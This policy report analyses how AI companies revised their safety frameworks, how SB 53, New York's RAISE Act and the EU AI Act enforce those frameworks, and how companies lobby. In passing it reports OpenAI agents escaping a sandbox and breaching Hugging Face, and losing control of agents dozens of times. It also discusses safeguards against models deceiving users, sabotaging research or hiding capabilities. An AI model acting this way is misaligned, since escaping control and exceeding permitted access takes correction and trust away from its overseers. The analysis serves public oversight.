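| Anthropic, March 2025 | Drops the deadline for defining the next level's tests | Looser |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Excludes more insiders from ASL-3 security | Looser |
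| Anthropic, February 2026 | Drops the pause commitment | Looser |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Requires regular risk reports that cover some internal models | Stricter |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Lets the trust request outside reviews | Stricter |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Rewrites the threshold for new weapons | Unclear: more ability, less harm |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Requires disclosure of redactions | Stricter |
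| Anthropic, July 2026 | Shows unredacted reports to fewer employees | Looser |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Adds safeguards against misalignment in internal use | Stricter |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Allows adjustments for competitors' releases | Looser |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Drops persuasion | Looser |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Announces a broader framework | Unclear until the text appears |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Adds manipulation, misalignment and internal deployment | Stricter |
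| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Drops the doubling example | Unclear: the new wording has no number |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Changes the measure for weapons | Looser in effect for Gemini 3 Pro |

The pause commitment mattered more than several duties to publish, so counting the rows in each direction is a poor measure of the overall change. Since February 2026, the balance of Anthropic's rules has shifted from what the company must do towards what it must disclose. Disclosure helps outsiders judge the company's decisions, but it does not replace a rule that would have made it stop.

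Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without offering more transparency in return. OpenAI, at least, has not publicly done so. In the months after the revision, it required more monitoring and isolation for its strongest models, in large part because of a breach of its own.

### Why a company cannot bind itself

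Companies need to revise their frameworks to some extent. They wrote the first ones before agents could do days of work alone, and if those rules could not be changed, they would by now require many useless tests and miss some real dangers. But companies that can revise their frameworks can also remove useful rules when they become inconvenient.

Suppose that Larkspur, the imaginary developer, has promised to pause if a model crosses a certain threshold. Pausing would cost it $2 billion in sales, while openly breaking the promise would cost it $3 billion as customers and staff left, so it would rather pause. But rewriting the framework first and publishing a thoughtful explanation would cost it only $500 million in lost trust, so Larkspur will do that instead.

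More generally, if a company cares only about cost, it keeps a promise while the cost of keeping it, *K*, is lower than both the cost of breaking it, *B*, and the cost of rewriting it, *R*. As models become more valuable, *K* rises, so a company may break or rewrite a promise in 2026 that it easily kept in 2023, even if its leaders are just as sincere. *R* may also fall over time, since people who have seen several rewrites are less shocked by the next one.

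Real companies do care about more than cost. Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped training in 2026 when their frameworks did not clearly require it. But a rule isn't needed if leaders would stop anyway, and they can rewrite it if they would rather continue. It makes a difference mainly when they are undecided, or when the embarrassment of rewriting it would deter them.

Public criticism is one of the few things that can raise *R*. The Center for AI Safety's statement did not restore Anthropic's promise, but it may make the next company hesitate before withdrawing one. Criticism can only have this effect if people notice and understand the change. They noticed when Anthropic dropped the pause commitment, but a wider exception in a footnote is much easier to miss.

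Anthropic has some procedures that make changes to its policy slower or more visible. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, the board approves them after consulting the trust, and the company publishes a list of them. But it doesn't have to publish the new text before the day it takes effect. Version 3.0 took effect on the day Anthropic announced it, so nobody outside the company had time to object while the old promise was still in force.

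A notice period would help. If looser rules had taken effect only 30 days after being announced, the old insider wording would still have applied when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. But Anthropic could shorten the notice period as easily as it changed the wording, unless somebody outside the company had to agree.

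## Can anyone outside a company enforce its framework?

By early December 2026, no regulator had publicly fined a company for breaking its safety framework or ordered one to follow it. Regulators had only recently gained the power to do so. The first frameworks were promises to the public, and such promises usually give no one the right to sue.

There are two main ways to make a safety framework enforceable. Lawmakers can require each company to publish a framework and follow it, so that a company that breaks its own rules also breaks the law. Officials can also use older laws against deceptive business practices, arguing that a company misled people by describing precautions it did not take. California now has a law requiring companies to publish and follow frameworks, and in November 2026 its attorney general used an older law against OpenAI.

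### Laws that require a framework

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 (Morrison Foerster, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply to those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These larger developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and they may not make misleading statements about whether they follow it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could lead to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

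Under California's SB 53, only the state's attorney general can seek a penalty. A company that fails to follow its own framework can be penalized up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The largest developers also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally. CalMatters notes that these summaries and the incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so officials may learn of dangers that the public cannot discover through records requests.

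New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act places similar duties on the same companies from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the final amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state attorney general can enforce some of the duties. New York also adds a specialised regulator, a new office in the department that supervises the state's banks and insurers, to run the scheme and enforce other duties, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's power to write further rules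 as broad.

The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. Its strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act requires developers of these models to assess and reduce the risk, but not to write a framework. That duty comes from a voluntary Code of Practice published in July 2025. Companies that sign it promise to write a safety and security framework, give it to the European Commission's AI Office, follow it, and publish a summary where necessary. A company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

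| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act and Code of Practice (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations, with most duties for those earning over $500 million a year | The same | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Must they publish a framework? | Yes | Yes | Signatories publish a summary where necessary, and the AI Office gets the full text |
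| Must they follow it? | Yes | Yes | Signatories, yes |
| Who can act on a breach? | The attorney general | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general | The European Commission |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| From when? | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |

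Only the European fine is large enough to worry a leading developer. In the first half of 2026, Gallagher reported that Anthropic was earning nearly $20 billion a year. A European fine of 3 per cent of that would be nearly $600 million, about the same as the maximum penalty for 600 violations of SB 53. The Commission can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, which might cost the company more than the fine.

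Larkspur, the imaginary developer, stood to lose $3 billion from customers and staff leaving if it openly broke its promise to pause. A $1 million fine would not change its decision about whether to pause. An official finding that Larkspur had broken the law might, because customers would find it harder to dismiss than a watchdog's complaint. Unlike a watchdog, the state can also demand internal documents.

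### How to comply by promising less

SB 53 lists subjects a framework must cover, such as thresholds, safeguards and internal use of models, but lets the company decide what to promise about each. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that the law sets a very low floor, which amounts to adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and being honest about it.

Suppose Larkspur's framework says that the company will not release a model if more than 1% of dangerous requests get past its filters. If testers then measure 2% and Larkspur releases the model anyway, the attorney general has a simple case. If a competitor whose framework promises only "appropriate safeguards" released the same model with the same filters, nobody could easily show that it had broken the law. The law therefore gives Larkspur a reason to remove the number, and allows it to do so at any time if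 it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days.

Anthropic and OpenAI both responded to SB 53 by writing a second document. Just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it and kept the RSP as a separate, voluntary policy. Gallagher calls the compliance document significantly thinner. It defines tiers of risk but does not tie any binding safeguards to them. So when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, it was changing the voluntary policy rather than the document it had written for the law.

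OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. The company presents it as both its framework under SB 53 and the public summary that the European code calls for. OpenAI also keeps its older Preparedness Framework. The differences between the two matter because a regulator trying to prove a breach of SB 53 will start with the newer one.

| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
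|---|---|---|
| Smallest harm covered | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion |
| Subjects | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, self-improvement | Cyberattacks, weapons (including nuclear), manipulation, loss of control |
| Highest cyber level | Critical | Tier 3, defined in almost the same words |
| What follows at that level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard | No release unless OpenAI judges the remaining risk acceptable |
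| Internal use | Safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use of a model rated High for cyberattacks | Covered "in some cases", for the risk that a model gets around oversight |

The newer text covers much smaller disasters and two additional dangers, but it is less strict where the older one was most demanding. Its Tier 3 for cyberattacks repeats the older text's definition of Critical but does not require a halt. OpenAI sets no tiers for manipulation and calls most of its tiers for loss of control exploratory. A model may proceed to further development and internal use if the company finds the remaining risk acceptable. When Astra reached the Critical level in the summer of 2026, the rule requiring OpenAI to halt was in the older document, which the company had not offered as its framework under SB 53.

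OpenAI has a fair reason to keep two texts. The laws use their own definitions and computing thresholds, and a company that wants to go further than the law should be able to say so without risking a fine each time it misses a goal. If every published goal became a legal duty, companies would probably publish fewer of them. But anyone who makes this defence also concedes the critics' point that the companies have kept their most detailed promises voluntary, and that the law mainly covers the promises they are confident of keeping.

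Gallagher argues that outside audits would not solve this problem, because an auditor who checked whether Anthropic had followed its compliance framework would probably find that it had. She contrasts this with company accounting in the United States, where an expert private board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board, so no company writes the rules its own auditors apply. Dean Ball, a policy writer she cites, says the loose wording of SB 53 is arguably a strength, because the technology changes too fast for lawmakers to define the best standards.

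Ball is probably right about lawmakers. A statute that fixed a list of hacking tests in 2025 would already have been useless for Astra. The accounting model partly addresses his objection, though, because it gives the drafting to specialists who can revise the standards often, rather than to the companies that have to meet them. New York's new office might move toward this model if it uses its powers to specify what a framework must contain.

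### GPT-5.3-Codex and the disputed rule

The first public dispute under SB 53 began five weeks after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project accused the company of breaking the law by leaving out safeguards that the Preparedness Framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

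OpenAI had added filters, account checks and other safeguards against people misusing the model. The Midas Project's complaint is that the company also needed safeguards against the model itself, in case it deceived its users, sabotaged research or hid what it could do.

The disputed rule is in a table in the April 2025 framework. For a model that is High in cybersecurity, one column describes the danger and the next lists the safeguards, including safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no condition attached. The condition that OpenAI relies on is in the danger column, where OpenAI writes that such a model could threaten its other protections "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. This is roughly the ability to carry out a long operation, such as a cyberattack, without a person directing it.

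OpenAI says the safeguards are necessary only if a model has both abilities. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company wrote that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous and that it would clarify the intended meaning in future versions. It told Fortune that the model had not shown long-range autonomy, according to indirect tests and the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group.

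OpenAI's reading has some support. The column about the danger presumably explains why the safeguards exist, and a model that cannot act alone for long is much less likely to escape or sabotage anything. A second table, on abilities that OpenAI was still studying, also links safeguards to autonomy. Under that table, OpenAI should require a report on safeguards against misalignment if a model with long-range autonomy is High or Critical in any area.

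The stricter reading still fits the text better. When a table has a column for duties, readers will look there for any limits on them, and the other duties in the same cell plainly apply to every High model. The second table also does not make the strict rule redundant, because the rule would extend the safeguards report to models that are High in biology or self-improvement. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher says that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a critic of company self-assessment, reached the same conclusion.

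OpenAI's reading would also have required it to know whether the model had long-range autonomy, but the company acknowledges in the system card that it lacked robust tests for this ability and had to use substitutes. OpenAI rated the model High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, yet it treated long-range autonomy as absent without a test that could rule it out. The system card also reports that a US government team saw the model make new discoveries after tens of hours of work on difficult hacking tasks. Working for a long time on a task set by people is not the same as running an attack alone, but the result should have made OpenAI less sure that the model lacked long-range autonomy.

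OpenAI did have some protection in place, because for about five months it had been using software to check what its models did inside the company. But the software checked actions after they had happened, and OpenAI wrote that these checks would not prevent harm well enough to satisfy a safeguards report for internal use. If the stricter reading is correct, OpenAI has come close to admitting that it fell short.

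The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should at least have clarified an unclear rule before releasing the model. This is its most persuasive point because it holds whichever reading of the rule is right. A company that explains a rule on the day it first applies is in much the same position as one that rewrites the rule that day.

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was unresolved in early December, with no fine, order or announced investigation. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. The Midas Project cannot bring its own case, because only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53.

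After the breach of Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had put the same safeguards in place properly. An official answer in the spring might have made the company strengthen its internal monitoring before July. By the time of the breach, OpenAI had published its newer framework, so the disputed sentence was no longer in its designated SB 53 document.

### What regulators have done since

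SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report that hundreds of agents had breached Hugging Face's systems. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that developers must tell the state only about incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED in July that he still thought it was strong. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that by September he was calling the gap a mistake. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI had asked the state in August to strengthen the law.

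California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the breach in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month. On 16 November he sued. The first page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. A public nuisance is, roughly, conduct that endangers or interferes with a whole community.

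California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He is seeking money and a court order to stop the risky conduct (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and that OpenAI took misalignment seriously and would keep working with Bonta's office.

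These are allegations, and no court has ruled on them. But the suit shows that the older laws can cover conduct that SB 53 does not. Bonta does not have to prove that OpenAI broke a particular sentence of its framework. He also alleges that the company misled people by assuring them that it ran its tests under strict control and constant monitoring, so OpenAI's voluntary statements may become evidence against it. This could lead companies to be more truthful or to publish less.

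Even a subpoena may not get a regulator much evidence. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, Johnson (2026) reports that Bonta, the state's attorney general, complains that OpenAI answered with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is accurate, METR and Redwood Research, which had more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of the breach, saw more of the evidence than the state did. Bonta's request was broader, covering every incident, and a company will naturally be more guarded with an official who may sue it. Still, it is odd that two nonprofits with no legal powers would have seen more than a state attorney general.

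Other officials have shown interest but have not gone as far. A coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI about the breach, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Duball wrote in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the Federal Trade Commission was also reportedly stepping up an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. Neither the states' demand nor the FTC inquiry is known to concern a violation of a framework.

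### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR staff members access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

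OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope it has agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

With this kind of access, evaluators could answer questions that have been impossible to settle from outside. An evaluator inside OpenAI could find out, for instance, which safeguards the company was running when it began using GPT-5.3-Codex internally. METR's position at Anthropic looks the stronger of its two, because its staff can notice a problem there without anyone first agreeing that the subject is within scope. OpenAI's arrangement has the advantage of four groups with different skills, so one may see what another has missed. Apollo, for example, looks for deception,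 while Goodfire studies what happens inside a model.

The terms on what evaluators can publish matter as much as their access. Both companies have good reasons to remove details such as a working jailbreak or a security weakness. But the facts a company is most entitled to keep secret are often closely related to the ones that would show whether it broke a rule. A report might give the date a model crossed a threshold but leave out which safeguards were missing. Delaying a report until after a release can do as much damage as redacting it. Readers could judge the redactions better if every report marked each one and gave the general reason for it, and if the evaluators could say publicly when they thought a redaction went too far.

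Amodei's comparison of such evaluators with bank supervisors is imperfect, because supervisors work for an agency with legal powers. The bank has to let them in, and the agency can punish it for what they find. METR can describe a broken promise, but it depends on customers, officials or Anthropic's own leaders to act. It also needs the companies' goodwill to keep its access, which may make it cautious in close cases. The record is still short, as the older of the two arrangements had been public for only seven weeks by early December.

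### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

Evaluators also depend on employees speaking frankly to them, and a dispute at OpenAI cast doubt on how free employees are to do so. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press gave both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

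The researchers reject this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he had been told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher may have permission to work with an evaluator and still send it something he was not allowed to share, and a company may enforce a reasonable rule in a way that frightens other employees. Outsiders have not seen the investigation or the messages, so they cannot tell whether the information was sensitive because it would have helped attackers or because it would have embarrassed OpenAI. The company's agreement with METR about five weeks later suggests that it was not trying to shut METR out.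 But employees who remember what happened in October may now check with a manager before answering METR's questions, which would weaken the agreement whatever OpenAI intended.

SB 53 protects employees who work on assessing or managing the most serious safety risks. A developer may not punish them for reporting a problem to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities endanger public health or safety, or that it has violated the law, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Since SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published framework, a report that the company has broken that framework should qualify. An employee who is punished anyway can sue without waiting for the attorney general, according to the law firm Steptoe.

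This protection may be SB 53's most useful addition to a framework, because employees are often the only people who know that a company has fallen short, as with OpenAI's pledge of computing power. But the protection depends on what an employee discloses and to whom. An employee who reports that OpenAI broke a promise found only in its Preparedness Framework, and not in the text it wrote for the law, might have to show that the breach also endangered the public.

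METR is a private nonprofit, so it is not one of the authorities that SB 53 names. A researcher who gives METR confidential information without permission probably has less protection than one who gives the same information to the attorney general, even though METR's staff are better able to understand it.

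## Do developers support binding rules when governments propose them?

On 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license the development of the most capable AI models, with the power to revoke the licence of a company that broke its safety standards. Such an agency could stop a company that wanted to continue, which a voluntary framework cannot do. Congress has not created one. When lawmakers have proposed milder rules, OpenAI has mostly opposed them or asked for different ones. Anthropic has supported more of them, sometimes after pressing for changes.

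### The EU AI Act and SB 1047

OpenAI was lobbying on the EU's AI Act before Altman testified. In September 2022 it sent EU officials a paper arguing that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 were not "high risk" in themselves, TIME reported the following June. This doesn't strictly contradict the testimony, since a company can want licences for much stronger models and light rules for GPT-3. Eight days after testifying, Altman told reporters that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the Act, which is harder to reconcile with his testimony. He took the statement back within days.

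When the EU published its Code of Practice in July 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act.

California's SB 1047 was a harder test of developers' support, because the legislature passed it in 2024 and only the governor's veto stopped it from becoming law. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. OpenAI opposed it in a letter to its author, Scott Wiener, arguing that Congress should regulate such models and that the bill would drive talent out of California. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise any of the bill's provisions. Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Elon Musk supported it, but his company xAI later released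 a model that broke the numerical limit in its own framework. Support for a bill is therefore a poor guide to how carefully a company behaves.

Anthropic first asked for amendments, including dropping a proposed state agency and limiting the state's power to punish a company before any harm had occurred. Legislators adopted many of them. Anthropic then wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though the company was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

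Amodei defended this approach in a long December 2026 post, translated into Chinese in 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He believed that Newsom would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company was neutral. Anthropic did not yet count as large. For several weeks he spent hours a day on the bill's text, and he wrote most of the letter proposing amendments. He says the other companies nearly softened their opposition but decided that even the amended bill was too strict, and that one investor made extreme threats to get Anthropic to oppose it outright.

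The public letters fit this account, but Amodei is the only source for the parts about the investor and the near-agreement. It is also hard to tell whether the compromise helped or did harm, because the amendments weakened the bill and it failed anyway. If Amodei judged the politics correctly, the stronger version would have failed too, so the amendments did no harm.

### SB 53 and the laws of other states

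SB 53 requires much less of large developers, who must publish and follow a framework. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025, before Newsom signed it. Meta and OpenAI lobbied against it, according to TechCrunch. In a letter to Newsom that did not name the bill, OpenAI asked California to treat a company as complying with state rules if it had signed the EU code or a testing agreement with the federal government.

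Some safety advocates accuse Anthropic of settling for a weak law. In the post translated by 凤凰网, Amodei answers that Anthropic had drafted something stronger, but the bill's authors had to compromise so that a second large company would at least stay neutral. He says the law then made it possible to push for stronger bills in five other states, and that Anthropic played a key part in passing one in Illinois, which he considers the strongest in the country.

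State laws matter so much because Congress has passed no equivalent. Some politicians and companies want Congress to override them. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to ban states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Amodei opposed the ban in the New York Times because it offered no federal rules in exchange. That March, OpenAI had asked the White House to give companies relief from state laws if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. The White House has since proposed its own framework for overriding state laws. The framework was not law when AGORA's database of AI policies recorded it in July (*White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, 2026).

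### Money for both sides

Federal lobbying records give only a rough idea of what the companies want, because they list the bills that lobbyists discussed but not whether the lobbyists supported or opposed them. OpenAI's reported spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000.

Election spending is far larger and more revealing. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections. That total combines money from opposing sides. Leading the Future, the largest network of super PACs (groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections), got much of its money from an OpenAI executive and investors in OpenAI. Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026) reports that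 such spending aimed to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers behind them. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival network, Public First, which supports candidates who favour regulation.

The OpenAI executive is Greg Brockman, its president. He donated as an individual, so his donations are not company policy. But he also signed the White House Accord for OpenAI and co-wrote the company's November call for limits on superintelligence. He has therefore been asking for restraint while funding campaigns against lawmakers who try to require it.

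Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, was the main target. The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, $21.3 million of it (42%) supporting or opposing him in one race for Congress, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of figures from The Intercept. He lost in June. Other lawmakers could easily conclude that writing an AI bill would hurt their careers.

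Few of the networks' advertisements would have told voters this. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 video campaigns. One advertisement praised a Democrat in Utah for fighting "MAGA", Trump's political movement, while another promoted a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior".

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that by autumn the groups were changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties. Only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general-election races. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that most of the Republicans they backed lost too. Republicans did badly overall that month, so the defeats may reveal little about how voters see AI.

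### What the companies asked Congress for in 2026

On 2 June 2026 OpenAI published a plan for a federal law. Under the plan, Congress would copy the rules that California, New York and Illinois had adopted, then stop states from regulating the same risks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, and outside auditors would check each year whether a company had followed its own framework.

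This plan goes further than the White House's executive order of the same week, which relied on voluntary testing, but it is much weaker than the licence Altman asked for in 2023. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a close reading for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) points out that CAISI could not block a release, and that a company could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The plan also depends on methods that do not exist yet for measuring loss of control and automated research. Khan's main worry is that Congress could cancel state laws in a day, while the tests meant to replace them might take years to develop, leaving people without the protection of either in the meantime.

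Eight days later Anthropic proposed letting the government block dangerous models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted compulsory tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. As written, this was the stricter proposal, because a company could lose the right to sell a model that failed the tests.

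Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, was more cautious. It would let the government block a model only if the model might cause at least $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, through a cyberattack, a biological weapon or an escape from its developer's control, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). An evaluator, whom the company could pay, would report such a danger within 72 hours. The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal judge to block the model, and no other agency could suspend it.

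In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) objects that mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so officials should be able to stop a model before arguing the case in court. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied to such criticism that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. He also said Anthropic took the damage threshold from California law and would revise the part on overriding state laws.

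Amodei later added another defence, writing that in his experience agencies that can block anything they like often become lax, while those that have to justify themselves to a court work more rigorously. That may well be true of routine approvals, but it is less convincing in an emergency, when a model could do damage before a court rules. A short automatic halt followed by a quick hearing would address both concerns, and Mowshowitz suggests something similar.

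Amodei, who had not read the draft, concedes that it overrode too much state law and that Anthropic should not have presented it as a seemingly complete bill. He describes it as one small part of a longer process, but a company spokesperson had told reporters that it represented the proposals Anthropic had been advocating since June. The text that staff gave to congressional offices should count as evidence of what Anthropic asks of Congress at least as much as its chief executive's essays do.

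### Amodei's five principles and OpenAI's limits

The first of those essays on slowing down, published in September, proposed that companies accept embedded evaluators, that democratic governments and industry agree on limits to the pace of AI, and that the United States seek coordination with China. Amodei committed Anthropic only to the evaluators, since a company cannot carry out the other two steps alone. Altman and Musk welcomed the essay. Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Jensen Huang, who runs the chip-maker Nvidia, disagreed with it.

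The second essay, published on 30 November, set out five principles for a law covering companies at or near the frontier. Anthropic already follows parts of them.

| What the law would require | What Anthropic was doing by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally | Risk reports every three to six months, which cover some internal models |
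| Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with power to block releases and internal training | Outside tests, but no outsider can block anything |
| Embedded evaluators with access like an employee's | Six METR staff since October |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help improve the next one | A wait of 14 days, as an experiment |
| No training or release past set levels of ability without matching gains in safety | A delay in training its next model and a pause in general releases, both on its own terms |

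Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic has begun holding back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and that some launches have slipped. She also reports that Anthropic said weeks earlier that it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. Under the RSP, meeting that threshold alone does not oblige the company to delay.

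The largest gap in the table is between the 14-day wait in the voluntary rule and the 60 to 90 days in the law Amodei wants. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calls the shorter wait inadequate. He imagines that six more generations of Claude separate a runaway in AI research from some far more dangerous level of ability. Six waits would then add at most 84 days under the voluntary rule and at most 360 to 540 under the law, since other work could go on during them.

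He also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and says that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with both points. Together they would expose Anthropic to stricter state rules and more lawsuits. Its exposure to state rules, at least, would be greater than under OpenAI's June plan.

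Later the same day, OpenAI's Altman and Brockman published their own statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In a post that Landymore quotes, Altman added that the limits could rise as safety measures improve. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants AI companies to agree on the limits and to have safeguards ready before each increase. Such a limit needs a scale, and Parekh notes that Amodei credited OpenAI with proposing one based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

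OpenAI already does some of what its June plan would require. It publishes frameworks, lets CAISI test models before release and has agreements with embedded assessors. The limits on superintelligence, by contrast, restrict nobody until companies or governments adopt them. Amodei warned in September that some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult, so an agreement among companies may need government approval.

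### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

The US government's most visible response was another voluntary promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), it describes four layers of protection: each company should control its models during training and use, have an internal team check the controls, hire an independent outside auditor, and have a committee of independent directors make sure problems get fixed.

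The second and third layers address weaknesses in many of the published frameworks, which lack internal or outside audits. But the accord creates no legal duties. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". His adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start". A company that skipped the outside audit would break a promise rather than a law, although a state might sue if the company claimed to have done the audit.

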